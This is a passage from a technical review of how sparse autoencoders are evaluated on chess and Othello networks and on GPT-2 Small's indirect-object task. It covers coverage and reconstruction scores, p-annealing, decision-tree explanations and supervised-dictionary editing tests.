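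A single latent is enough to put a piece on the board, so errors can build up. Suppose ten latents all indicate a knight on f3. Each is on in the same 95 positions where the knight is present and in five where it is absent, and no two latents share any of those five. Every latent has a precision of 0.95 and qualifies. Together they predict the knight in 145 positions and are right in 95, a precision of 0.66. Testing on the new games also exposes latents that qualified by luck, such as one that was on three times in the first 1,000 games and was right each time.

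The researchers stress that the rule is only one way to recover a board from the latents and that others might give quite different results. For example, a linear probe trained on the latents could weigh evidence from several latents at once, which this rule can't do. The rule's advantage is that a person can see why it put each piece where it did.

### Scores on the trained networks

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game. The table gives the best scores for recovering the pieces or discs.

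| Game and measure | Best SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These scores are far above those of SAEs trained on networks with random weights. They are also the best of many attempts, so a typical SAE does worse. The SAE with the best coverage is not necessarily the one with the best reconstruction.

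The Othello result is considerably better than Huben's. His SAE succeeded only on empty squares, which Karvonen and colleagues leave out, so their 0.52 comes entirely from latents that indicate whose disc is on a square. However, the coverage scores for Othello and chess are less alike than they look. An Othello board is about half full on average over a whole game, so a given square holds one of "my" discs roughly a quarter of the time. A latent that was always on would get an F1 of about 0.4 for such a property without distinguishing between positions. A particular chess piece is on a particular square much less often, so a latent has to be more selective to reach 0.48.

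The large gap between coverage and reconstruction has a simple explanation if latents represent configurations. Take 1,000 positions, 100 of which have a white knight on f3, and an SAE with four latents that each represent the knight together with some other piece. Each latent is on in a different 25 of the 100 positions and never on when the knight is absent. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 score is

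$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.4$$

The property contributes 0.4 to coverage, because coverage uses only the best latent. Board reconstruction counts all four latents as signs of the knight. Together they detect it in all 100 positions, so the property is fully recovered.

If *n* such latents divide a property equally, each has an F1 of 2/(*n* + 1), which is 0.67 for two latents, 0.5 for three and 0.18 for ten. The measured coverage is therefore about what we would expect if a typical property were divided among three latents, but the average could just as well come from some properties with nearly perfect latents and others with very poor ones.

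Karvonen and colleagues explain the gap the same way. They say many latents are high-precision classifiers for configurations such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. They looked at some of these latents individually, but Karvonen writes in his post that they did not measure how interpretable such latents are in general.

High reconstruction alone would be weak evidence that an SAE has separated the board into meaningful parts. Gao and colleagues' lookup table would be an extremely wide SAE in which each latent covers one tiny region of the activation space. All the positions in a region would have almost the same board, so its latent would predict every piece on it with high precision. Board reconstruction would be nearly perfect, but coverage would be close to zero. The real SAEs are far from this extreme, with only 4,096 or 8,192 latents and coverage of around one half, but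 the example shows why the researchers want an SAE to score well on both measures.

The SAEs also score lower than the probes, by 0.13 on chess reconstruction and 0.04 on Othello. Karvonen and colleagues take this to suggest that SAEs miss some of the information in the activations. That may be right, but some of the gap could come from the recovery rule, which ignores every latent with precision below 0.95, however informative.

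After submitting the paper, the researchers also applied both measures directly to the neurons in the networks' MLP layers. Karvonen's post describes the results as surprisingly good, especially on Othello, although the SAEs still did better on reconstruction. The Othello result fits Lin and colleagues' discovery of neurons that detect patterns of discs. It also means that SAEs have a smaller advantage over the network's own neurons than over random weights.

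The paper's two tables disagree on the best SAE's scores for the chess board. The appendix table gives 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, while the other gives 0.48 and 0.85. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The probe scores and the random-weights scores match across the tables, so the difference affects only the SAEs trained on the real network. The public collection *chess saes* contains several batches of SAEs for this network, and the two tables may report different batches, but that is a guess. The scores for strategic properties also come from the appendix table, so it is safer to compare them with the board scores in that table.

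### Strategic properties in chess

The probes set a ceiling close to 1 for piece positions, but a much lower one for some strategic properties.

| Property | Linear probe | Best SAE coverage | Best SAE reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
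| The opponent threatens a given square | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| The player can legally move to a given square | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| The player can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| There is a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Perhaps the most impressive result is the SAE's latent for en passant, which scores 0.90. En passant is a pawn capture that is legal only on the move right after an enemy pawn advances two squares and lands beside one's own pawn. The opportunity is rare, and the transcript doesn't explicitly mark it.

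The perfect score for check is less impressive because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* describes a test in which the network was given a game with White in check but the plus sign left out. Almost none of the latents that normally predict check well were active, and the network had almost a 40% chance of making an illegal move that ignored the check. So these latents seem to reflect the network's internal state quite faithfully, but they represent something closer to "the transcript has just marked a check" than to a fact the network has worked out from the board. Raising their activations made the network much more likely to move its king, so they do affect its play.

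A pinned piece can't move without exposing its king to attack, and a fork attacks two or more valuable pieces at once. The probe scores 0.67 for pins and 0.68 for forks. Karvonen and colleagues take these scores to suggest that the network doesn't represent these properties linearly, and they say more experiments are needed to establish whether it represents them at all. The SAE's 0.33 for pins should be compared with the probe's 0.67 rather than with 1, because an SAE can't be expected to isolate a property that the network may not represent. Even by that comparison, the SAE captures much less than the probe does.

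The list may also define the property more broadly than any latent does. One latent the researchers inspected responds to moves that block a diagonal check and so leave the blocking piece pinned, anywhere on the board. It is a precise detector of that kind of pin, but it misses pins that arise in other ways. A reconstruction score of 0.20 implies that all the high-precision latents for pins together catch only about one pinned position in nine, assuming they stay about as precise on new games. If the network recognizes several kinds of pin separately, the SAE has latents for few of them.

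For pins, forks and giving check, reconstruction is lower than coverage, the reverse of the pattern for pieces, because reconstruction uses only latents with at least 95% precision. A latent with precision and recall of 0.9 would contribute 0.9 to coverage but nothing to reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues say that few latents indicate an available check with 95% precision, though at least one has an F1 of 0.54.

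### Larger dictionaries and a different penalty

Karvonen and colleagues wanted the two measures mainly for comparing SAE training methods. SAEs score highest on them at the bend in the curve of fidelity against sparsity, where allowing more active latents starts to improve fidelity only slightly. Interpretability researchers already favored SAEs from this region, and Karvonen and colleagues found that the latents there also made the most sense when inspected by hand. Fidelity and sparsity, which can be measured without labels, are therefore useful for finding roughly the right settings.

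Coverage and reconstruction are less useful for choosing between SAEs that are all near the bend. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents do equally well on sparsity and fidelity, but the larger ones have better coverage and reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues expected the larger SAEs to be better and count this result in favor of their measures. But some of the improvement may be automatic, because neither measure penalizes extra latents. Coverage picks the best latent for each property, and the larger SAEs have twice as many to choose from. Reconstruction likewise has more latents that might pass the precision threshold.

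The comparison of training methods at a fixed size avoids this problem. Karvonen and colleagues propose a method called *p*-annealing, which changes the sparsity penalty during training. Ideally, training would penalize the number of active latents, but that number jumps from one whole value to the next, so gradient descent can't follow it. The L1 penalty is easier to work with, but it doesn't distinguish between one latent with an activation of 4 and four latents with an activation of 1. Both cost 4. The new penalty raises each activation to a power *p*:

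$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})^{p}$$

With *p* = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and as *p* approaches 0 it approaches the number of active latents. At *p* = 0.2, the penalty is about 1.3 for the single latent and still 4 for the four latents, so it now favors the sparser solution.

It should also reduce shrinkage. The penalty pulls each activation towards zero with a strength equal to its slope, *p f*^(*p*−1). At *p* = 0.2, this is about 1.26 for an activation of 0.1 but only 0.07 for an activation of 4, so the penalty pushes weak activations towards zero and barely changes strong ones.

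Starting with a low *p* works badly because the penalty then has many local minima where training can get stuck. The researchers keep *p* at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lower it steadily to 0.2. At each change, they use the latent activations from recent batches to rescale λ and keep the penalty's total strength about the same. When they first tried a constant λ, the penalty was far too weak early in training.

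Standard SAEs trained with *p*-annealing had better coverage, sparsity and fidelity than those trained with a constant L1 penalty. Their coverage was about the same as that of gated SAEs, which need more computation. In some chess comparisons, gated SAEs recovered more of the network's prediction loss, so which method is better can depend on the kind of measure. According to Karvonen's post, the SAEs trained with *p*-annealing usually scored best on the board measures.

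The post also describes a failure that was not obvious from sparsity and fidelity. The researchers reused the settings of a good layer 6 SAE at every other layer, and most of the results looked reasonable on the label-free measures. But the chess SAE at layer 3 had fewer than 100 latents that were ever active, and it did very badly on the board measures.

### Explaining each latent with a formula

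To measure coverage, one starts from a property and looks for a latent that matches it. One can also start from a latent and look for a combination of properties that explains it, so a latent can count as explained even if its configuration was not listed as a separate property. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) does this for a small network that plays Othello on a 6 × 6 board, with six layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream. When a position has *k* legal moves, on average 99.62% of the network's top *k* predictions are legal.

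Zhang trained an SAE with 8,192 latents at each layer. The SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and turns it off when its input is below that value. A top-k SAE had worked poorly in early trials because it activates the same number of latents on simple positions as on complicated ones. Zhang also trained the SAEs to preserve the network's predictions rather than to rebuild its activations. With any one of the SAEs in place, the network's accuracy was still at least 99.3%.

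To explain a latent, Zhang fitted a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction of whether the latent is on. The questions come from a list of about 700 properties, including what is on each square, which discs the last move flipped, the most recent moves and the number of legal moves. Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 score of at least 0.99, or the best tree with up to ten levels of questions if none scored that high.

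| Layer | Latents analyzed | Explained with F1 above 0.99 | Explained with F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 617 | 36% | 50% |
| 2 | 714 | 28% | 61% |
| 3 | 663 | 21% | 64% |
| 4 | 351 | 15% | 64% |
| 5 | 460 | 10% | 59% |
| 6 | 4,108 | 7% | 43% |

Zhang emphasizes that the share of latents with nearly perfect explanations falls steadily across layers, and concludes that early layers hold simple facts while later ones hold complex representations. But at the lower threshold of 0.90, the share rises in the middle layers and falls clearly only in the last. The later latents may still follow describable patterns, but less exactly, rather than represent something wholly different.

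The best-explained SAE latents are mostly very simple. Zhang's examples from the first four layers all have rules such as "nobody has played on square 16 yet", meaning the square is empty. Huben's SAE had also succeeded only on empty squares. Rules about whose disc is on a square appear in later layers and are usually less exact. An SAE could therefore do well on this test with latents that ignore flips, yet score poorly on coverage of a list like Karvonen and colleagues', which leaves out empty squares. A tree can show that a latent stands for an unexpected combination of properties, but unlike coverage, it can't show that the SAE has no latent for some important property.

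The F1 scores are not comparable with those for coverage, because Zhang fitted the trees to samples with equal numbers of positions where the latent is on and off. Suppose a latent is on in 100 of 10,000 positions, and a tree correctly identifies 99 of these but also includes 1% of the others. On a balanced sample, its F1 is 0.99. On all 10,000 positions, it makes 99 correct predictions and 99 false ones, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.66. Many latents are rarely on, so some of the nearly perfect rules would probably have much lower F1 scores at natural frequencies. Zhang also analyzed latents with as few as three examples of each kind, which a tree can easily fit.

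Zhang fitted random forests of 100 trees each to see whether single trees were too simple. For about 20% of the SAE latents, neither method reached an F1 of 0.9. Zhang concludes that the list of 700 properties lacks whatever these latents represent. Zhang also reports that a single tree explains 70% of the latents with an F1 above 0.9, but the counts in the table add up to only 50%, so these percentages are uncertain.

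Singh and colleagues earlier fitted trees to the neurons of Othello-GPT, with less exact results. Zhang attributes the improvement to the SAE, arguing that a single neuron mixes several features. But the neuron scores measure how well a tree predicts the size of the activation, while Zhang's trees only have to predict whether a latent is on, so part of the improvement may come from the easier task.

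Zhang also tested whether the network uses the latents by changing them during a game. In one test, Zhang switched off the third-layer latent for "nobody has played on square 16 yet". The probability that the network would play there fell by more than 90% at all 14 points where the move was legal. In another test, Zhang switched off ten fifth-layer latents whose rules include an opponent's disc on square 20. The total probability of four moves that would be legal only without that disc rose from 20.0% to 34.1%, compared with 20.4% in a control with an unrelated latent. All these tests come from a single game, so they are only case studies. But the second one matters for coverage, because the information about one disc was spread over as many as ten latents and coverage would have counted only the best one.

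## Comparing autoencoders with a supervised dictionary

The board-game measures score latents by what they indicate about a position. On the indirect-object task, researchers can also test whether latents can be used to change the network's output. They know roughly which attention heads carry which information, so they can change one fact inside the network, such as the indirect object's name, and see whether GPT-2 Small's answer changes to match. Makelov and colleagues test SAEs this way. For comparison, they run the same test on a supervised dictionary, a set of vectors that they compute from labelled prompts.

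### The supervised dictionary and its edits

The labels are three attributes: the indirect object's name (IO), the subject's name (S) and which of the two comes first (Pos). At each location in the circuit, every value of an attribute gets its own vector. The vector for "Mary" as the indirect object is the average activation over prompts where Mary has that role, minus the average over all prompts:

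$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{IO=Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{a}(p) \mid \text{IO}(p)=\text{Mary}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{a}(p)\big]$$

Here **a**(*p*) is the activation of one attention head on prompt *p*. If the three attributes account for what the head represents, the activation should be close to the overall average plus three of these vectors:

$$\mathbf{a}(p) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{a}(p)\big] + \mathbf{u}_{\text{IO}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{S}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{Pos}}$$

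Each vector always has a coefficient of 1, whereas an SAE can vary the coefficients of its latents. The restriction is reasonable for this task because a name either is the indirect object or isn't. The researchers computed the vectors from 20,000 prompts for all 26 heads in the circuit.

To change the indirect object from John to Mary, the researchers subtract the vector for John and add the one for Mary. To find out what this edit should do, they run the model on a counterfactual prompt that differs only in that name, and copy the activation from that run into the original one. Edit accuracy is the share of edits after which the model predicts the same next token as it does with the copied activation. The edit has to match that prediction even when it is incorrect, so if the copied activation makes the model predict "the", the edit must do so too.

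The researchers edit a whole group of heads at once, such as all the name movers and their backups, because changing a single head often has too little effect to alter the prediction. If the copied activation doesn't alter it either, an edit that does nothing counts as accurate. They prepare all the edited activations beforehand and insert them together. When they edited the heads in sequence, the changes in layer 9 carried over to a name mover in layer 10, which then received the same edit again.

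In their May 2024 preprint, Makelov and colleagues reported that supervised edits of IO and Pos gave the same prediction as the copied activation more than 80% of the time in every group of heads. Edits of the subject's name are harder to score because copying the activation usually leaves the prediction unchanged. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the subject's identity affects the answer less than its position does. The main comparison with SAEs therefore covers only IO and Pos.

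### Comparing abilities instead of vectors

A simpler comparison would pair each supervised vector with the most similar latent and measure how well they match. Makelov and colleagues avoid this for two reasons. Latents don't come with labels, so someone has to search for the ones that concern a given name. And an SAE may divide up the activation differently but just as usefully. For example, several latents might each represent "John is the indirect object" in a different context. None of them would match the supervised vector well, but removing the active ones could still remove the information that John is the indirect object.

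Makelov later found some evidence that pairing would be misleading. He measured how closely the latents' directions matched the supervised vectors at each location. The match was fairly close for IO but much weaker for Pos, which he suspects the SAEs split among several latents. Gated SAEs matched the supervised vectors slightly less closely than standard SAEs but were better at editing, so ranking the two designs by similarity would have put them in the wrong order.

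The researchers test whether edits to the latents can match the effects of the same number of edits with the supervised vectors. The supervised dictionary shows how much editing can achieve at each location. Without it, a poor score could mean either that the SAE had failed or that no method could edit that location precisely.

### Choosing which latents to change

Let **a**ₛ be the activation on the source prompt and **a**ₜ the activation on the counterfactual, or target, prompt. The SAE gives each of them a list of active latents. An edit removes a set *R* of the latents active on the source and adds a set *A* of those active on the target, with at most *k* changes in total. The aim is to get as close as possible to the target activation:

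$$\min_{R,\,A}\ \Big\lVert \mathbf{a}_s - \sum_{i \in R} f_i(\mathbf{a}_s)\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{i \in A} f_i(\mathbf{a}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_i - \mathbf{a}_t \Big\rVert_2 \qquad |R \cup A| \le k$$

With *k* = 2, an edit can remove one latent and add another, just as a supervised edit swaps one vector for another. The changes apply to the original activation rather than to the SAE's reconstruction, so anything the SAE fails to reconstruct stays unchanged.

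Finding the best sets can take a long time. If 25 latents are active on each prompt, there are 50 candidates, which make 1,225 pairs but almost 16 million sets of six. No known method solves the general problem efficiently, so the researchers use a greedy algorithm, which makes the most helpful single change at each step but may not find the best combination.

Makelov and colleagues describe the objective as an intuitive heuristic that takes little compute. However, two activations can be close together and still differ in a direction that strongly affects later layers. Choosing latents by their effect on the logit difference would be a more direct test, but it would require running the rest of the model for each candidate.

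The algorithm compares each candidate with the target activation, so it can choose different latents for every prompt and doesn't require an interpretation of any of them. The researchers call these edits interpretation-agnostic. A successful edit shows that the SAE contains a small set of latents that would make the change, but not that a person could have found them without the target activation.

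Interpretation-aware edits come closer to testing that. For each name, the researchers rank the latents by their F1 score as classifiers for that name. They then remove the *k*/2 highest-ranked latents active on the source and add the *k*/2 highest-ranked latents active on the target. The ranking is the same for every prompt, but the strengths of the added latents come from the target activation.

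This method can miss useful latents. One latent at a name-mover head is active for 23 indirect objects, including Emily, Ethan and Eric, and has an F1 score of 0.86 for the whole set. For Emily alone, its precision would be about 1 in 23 if the names were equally common, so its F1 would be about 0.08 even with perfect recall. It would therefore rank low for Emily, even if removing it were an important part of removing her name.

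### An edit from "John" to "Mary"

Take the source prompt "When John and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", where John is the indirect object. The target prompt has Mary in place of John. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the activations at one head exactly, with three active latents on each prompt and all directions perpendicular:

| Latent | Activation on source | Activation on target |
|---|---|---|
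| John is the indirect object | 3 | 0 |
| Mary is the indirect object | 0 | 3 |
| Tom is the subject | 2 | 2 |
| The indirect object comes first | 2 | 2 |

The two activations are √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, apart. Removing the John latent reduces the distance to 3, and adding the Mary latent reduces it to 0. Removing either of the other active latents would increase the distance, so the greedy algorithm finds the right swap. The interpretation-aware method makes the same choice here because the John and Mary latents are perfect classifiers for their names. The edit counts as accurate if the model predicts "Mary" after the researchers make such a swap at all the name movers, as it does with the copied activations.

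Now suppose that the SAE divides each name equally between two latents, each with an activation of about 2.1. An edit with *k* = 2 can make only half the necessary changes, which leaves the edited activation 3 away from the target, and the model may still predict "John". With *k* = 4, the edit would be exact. An SAE can therefore contain all the information about the names and still do badly when few changes are allowed.

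The opposite problem occurs when an SAE combines too many features in one latent. Suppose one latent represents "John is the indirect object, Tom is the subject and John comes first", and another represents the same combination with Mary in place of John. Swapping them produces exactly the right activation with *k* = 2, but the SAE hasn't separated the name from the other features. The researchers' prompts draw on 216 names, so an SAE would need about 93,000 latents to cover every combination, far more than any SAE in the study has. An SAE that combines features less completely could still gain some of its accuracy this way.

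Makelov and colleagues guard against this by measuring how much of the activation an edit removes. They give each latent a weight, which is its share of the reconstruction:

$$\text{weight}(i) = \frac{f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{b}_d)}{\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{b}_d \rVert_2^2}$$

The weights of all active latents add up to 1. A weight can be negative if the latent points against the rest of the reconstruction, but in practice the negative weights are tiny. Edit magnitude is the total weight of the latents that the edit removes. In the first example it is 9/(9 + 4 + 4), or about 0.53. For the latent that represents the whole combination, it is 1, because the edit replaces the entire reconstruction.

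Even a precise edit can have a high magnitude. Where a head represents mostly the indirect object's name, editing that name has to replace most of the activation, so the researchers compare each SAE edit with the supervised edit at the same location. Editing is a stronger test of whether an SAE separates the attributes where a location represents several of them. Many heads in the circuit carry both the subject's name and its position, and the queries of one name mover, which help determine where it attends, carry all three attributes.

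### Good reconstructions and poor edits

Before testing edits, the researchers checked whether the SAEs' reconstructions preserve the information needed for the task. They trained task SAEs on activations from IOI prompts and full-distribution SAEs on activations from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that resembles GPT-2's training data.

The sufficiency check resembles loss recovered, but its score is the share of the normal logit difference that remains when reconstructions replace the activations. The necessity check removes the reconstruction, leaving only the average activation and the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If that part contains nothing relevant, the model should do as badly as it does with the average alone. The necessity score is 1 when the two results match and falls as they differ more.

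Standard task SAEs, which the paper calls "vanilla", do well on both checks, and full-distribution SAEs do not. The preprint had described the task SAEs' approximation less favorably, as "significantly worse, but not catastrophically bad" compared with the supervised dictionary. Neither check depends on the choice of attributes, so a low score counts against an SAE however it divides up the activation. But a high score is little evidence that one attribute can be changed without disturbing the others.

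Editing separates the SAEs much more clearly. Makelov and colleagues plot the accuracies of SAE edits and describe them in words but don't list the values, so the table shows only the order of the results.

| Dictionary | Training data | Edits that change two latents or vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Labelled IOI prompts | Over 80% agreement for IO and Pos |
| Top-k SAE, three active latents | IOI prompts | Competitive with supervised |
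| Gated SAE | IOI prompts | Competitive with supervised, generally a little behind top-k |
| Standard SAE | IOI prompts | Markedly worse than supervised |
| Standard SAE | General web text | Worse still |

Allowing more changes barely helped the standard task SAEs. The full-distribution SAEs often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect, and sometimes even that many failed. Their edits also removed much more of the activation than supervised edits did, often almost all of it. An edit that large is close to copying in the whole target activation, which would work with almost any dictionary. In the preprint, Makelov and colleagues found that these SAEs edited about as well as task SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed random throughout training.

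Yet many of the full-distribution SAEs' latents are interpretable. Only some latents are ever active on IOI prompts, but a good number of those have an F1 score above 0.8 for a name, a position or a combination of the two. They look much like the latents of the task SAEs. They also fit the known roles of the heads, since the name movers have latents for the indirect object's name and the duplicate-token heads have latents for the subject's name. An SAE can therefore have latents that classify an attribute well even if no small set of its latents controls that attribute.

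An experiment on the name movers' outputs, with no limit on the number of latents edited, suggests why. It set every latent with an F1 score above a chosen threshold to its value on the counterfactual prompt. The model usually predicted the new name when the threshold was 0.6, but did so significantly less often at 0.7 and 0.8. Much of the information about the name was evidently in latents that were only moderately good classifiers.

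The comparison between the two kinds of training data isn't entirely fair to the full-distribution SAEs. They take more compute to train, so the researchers tried fewer settings. Each had 8,192 latents, versus 1,024 for the standard task SAEs, but 20% to 90% of the 8,192 were almost never active. The researchers also tested only the standard design on general text, so it's unclear how much of the gap a gated or top-k SAE would close. They did try top-k SAEs in a small test on another task, with a model trained only on simple children's stories. These SAEs were trained on the same stories and also fell short of the supervised dictionary, but the stories are much narrower than general text.

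### How the verdict changed

The preprint's abstract concluded that SAEs were "not as successful as supervised features in controlling the model". The version published at the 2025 ICLR conference calls gated and top-k SAEs competitive with supervised features. The two versions used nearly the same editing test on different SAEs.

For the preprint, the researchers trained only standard SAEs and did not tune them thoroughly, since their main aim was to develop the test. For each location, they chose an SAE with a good balance between sparsity and the logit difference recovered by its reconstructions. They warned that more tuning might give significantly better results.

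Makelov then searched more widely, training standard and gated SAEs on 20,000 IOI prompts with four strengths of the sparsity penalty and 2,000 passes through the data. Under a new training schedule, he reset inactive latents at two points and lowered the learning rate towards the end. He saved each SAE at 14 points during training, which gave 56 candidates of each design at every location. From these he chose the one whose edits came closest to the target activations.

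The gated SAEs almost matched the supervised dictionary with only two changes. They removed more of the activation than the supervised edits did, but far from all of it. The standard SAEs had the same training schedule and kind of search but were much less accurate, so better tuning alone can't explain the gated SAEs' success.

Makelov chose the best of 56 SAEs by a measure very close to the test, so the result shows how well an SAE can do rather than how well a typical one does. Someone with no supervised knowledge of the task would also have no counterfactual prompts for making this selection.

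The top-k SAEs, which he added later, are less open to this objection. He fixed the number of active latents at three and used only the SAEs from the end of training, but they still did better overall than the gated SAEs, except at interpretation-aware editing of IO. However, the number three came from the hypothesis that each activation represents three attributes, so these SAEs were given the correct number of attributes even though they had no labels.

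Makelov also checked whether the usual label-free measures could have identified the best SAEs for editing. Sparser SAEs tended to produce edited activations closer to the target. The recovered logit difference predicted editing quality less well and less consistently. This makes sense because each edit could change only a limited number of latents. In the later experiments, the SAEs trained with the weakest sparsity penalty preserved almost all of the logit difference but had 20 to 30 active latents, so changing two of them would usually alter only a small part of the activation. Those trained with the strongest penalty had three or four. The SAEs in the preprint were chosen partly for accurate reconstruction, which may have favored ones that were poor for editing.

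In the preprint, interpretation-aware edits with task SAEs were not much worse than interpretation-agnostic ones. With the improved SAEs from the search, relying on interpretations reduced accuracy more, though the edits still worked to a useful degree. Perhaps edits with the earlier SAEs worked so poorly that there was little accuracy to lose. The claim that SAEs rival the supervised dictionary is strongest when an algorithm with access to the target activation chooses the latents.

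### Attributes chosen by the evaluator

Makelov and colleagues say a central limitation of their test is that they chose the attributes themselves, rather than taking them from the SAE or the network. This choice affects the test even when the edits ignore the latents' interpretations, because the attributes determine the counterfactual prompts. They acknowledge that an SAE that divides the activation into other meaningful parts might need many changes to replace one name, and so score badly.

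The researchers reply that the attributes are not arbitrary. Wang and colleagues had already found that the circuit uses them, and the supervised dictionary built from them passes the tests of reconstruction and editing. A dictionary built from another plausible set of attributes, the first, second and third names in each prompt, approximated the model's behavior poorly. The researchers also point out that the test allows an SAE to represent an attribute in any way, as long as a few latents are enough to change it.

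In the preprint, Makelov and colleagues also argue that people who want to control a model will want to change things they understand, such as who receives the book, so it is useful to know whether an SAE lets them do so even if the network's own units are different. This is a good defense of the test as a measure of usefulness. But the objection still applies to the test as a measure of whether the SAE has found the network's units, since the researchers accept that fundamentally different sets of attributes could fit the model's computations just as well.

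### What success on IOI prompts can show

Task SAEs are trained without the labels, but their training prompts make the attributes easy to find. The sentences come from a few templates, so grammar and general subject matter barely vary, while the names vary a great deal, independently of their order. Most of the variation in activations at a head that takes part in the task is therefore likely to come from the three attributes. The supervised dictionary approximates the activations well with only three vectors per prompt, which supports this.

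An SAE trained on these activations has little else to represent. On general text, the same head may respond to many other patterns, and an SAE trained on that text has to divide its latents among all of them. A name's role in a sentence with two people and a gift is then a rare detail, so representing it slightly wrong adds very little to the training loss.

Gated and top-k SAEs did much better than standard SAEs trained on the same prompts, so the favorable training data doesn't fully explain their success. They also can't have succeeded just by memorizing the training sentences, because the test prompts used a template, objects and places that were not in the training set. Even with this data, at one name mover whose queries represent both names, the researchers found latents for nearly all the indirect objects but for few of the subjects.

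The result therefore suggests that when the data vary mainly in a few known attributes, an SAE of a suitable design can separate those attributes well enough to change one at a time. This could help someone who already knows which task to study and can generate thousands of prompts for it. But much of the interest in SAEs comes from the hope that they will reveal features nobody thought to look for, and the full-distribution SAEs are the more relevant test of that.

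## Different sparse descriptions of the same activations

An SAE can do badly on the editing test because it describes the activations using features other than the ones named in advance. Quite different sets of vectors can add up to the same activations, and only some of those sets include a vector for the indirect object's name or for the order of the names. The training loss doesn't always favor the sets that do.

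### Five dictionaries for the same prompts

Makelov and colleagues examined several dictionaries that could in principle describe GPT-2 Small's activations on IOI prompts. The simplest is their own supervised dictionary, which has 434 vectors. Each of the 216 names has one vector for each of its two possible roles, and two more vectors represent the order of the names.

Another dictionary uses two vectors for each name. One represents the gender that people usually associate with the name, and a smaller one distinguishes John, for example, from the other men. This description is still sparse, and changing a name takes at most two swaps. The small vector for John is active exactly when John has the role, so its precision and recall are perfect. But it can point in quite a different direction from the supervised vector for John, which includes the gender part. The usual measure of this difference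 is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the gender part is three times as long as the small vector and perpendicular to it, the small vector's cosine similarity with the supervised one is only 0.32. In the researchers' supervised tests, this dictionary did no better than the simplest one.

A dictionary can also have vectors for overlapping pairs of names. Take John, Mary and Tom, with supervised vectors **u**, and define

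$$\mathbf{p}_{JM} = \tfrac12(\mathbf{u}_J + \mathbf{u}_M - \mathbf{u}_T), \quad \mathbf{p}_{JT} = \tfrac12(\mathbf{u}_J + \mathbf{u}_T - \mathbf{u}_M), \quad \mathbf{p}_{MT} = \tfrac12(\mathbf{u}_M + \mathbf{u}_T - \mathbf{u}_J)$$

Then **p**_JM + **p**_JT = **u**_J, and the corresponding sums give the vectors for Mary and Tom. The pair vectors therefore reproduce all three names exactly, but each is active for two names. If the names are equally common, a pair vector has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 for either of its names. Replacing John with a name from outside the trio takes two swaps.

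The dictionary at the other extreme has one vector for each whole prompt, roughly 93,000 in all. A vector for a prompt in which John is the indirect object has perfect precision for that property, but its recall is 1 in 430, because John can appear with any of 215 subjects, in either order.

The researchers also computed a dictionary with one vector for each combination of name, role and order, such as "John is the indirect object and comes first". It has 864 vectors, two of which are active on each prompt. Such a dictionary can match the simplest one if each of its vectors is the sum of a name vector and half of the order vector, and the computed vectors were roughly equal to these sums. The two dictionaries give nearly the same reconstructions. Depending on the type of head and activation, the simplest dictionary's reconstructions account for 91% to 100% of the variance in those from the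 864-vector dictionary.

The table compares all five in an idealized case where the supervised vectors for the two names and the order are perpendicular and have length 1. The L1 cost is the total latent activation that an SAE with these directions would need for one prompt.

| Dictionary | Active vectors | L1 cost | Swaps to change a name | Cosine with the supervised name vector | Precision for the name | Recall for the name |
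|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per name | 3 | 3.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gender plus a small correction | 5 | 3.53 | 1 or 2 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs of names | 5 | 4.46 | 1 or 2 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Name combined with order | 2 | 2.24 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whole prompt | 1 | 1.73 | 1, which replaces everything | 0.58 | 1 | 0.002 |

All five reconstruct the activations equally well, so reconstruction error can't distinguish between them. Only the two that merge attributes are sparser than the supervised dictionary. An SAE's directions have length 1, so the L1 penalty for representing a vector with a single direction is the vector's length. The length of a sum is never greater than the sum of the lengths, so merging parts that occur together never raises the penalty.

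The number of latents limits merging. The standard task SAEs had 1,024, far too few to have one for each whole prompt but enough to have one for each of the 864 combinations of name, role and order. In the idealized case, an SAE of that size would have a lower loss with latents for those combinations than with the supervised vectors, but it would have no latent for order alone. Changing the order would then take two swaps, so the SAE would fail a test that allows only one.

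The real SAEs only partly fit this calculation. Makelov and colleagues found some latents for a name in a particular position, but their experiments suggest that both the task SAEs and the full-distribution SAEs were most like the pair dictionary, with latents for small, overlapping groups of names. That dictionary has the highest L1 penalty in the table, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the result. SAEs trained on general text may have too few latents to represent single names, but the standard task SAEs had more than twice as many latents as the supervised dictionary has vectors. Training may not have reached the best available solution.

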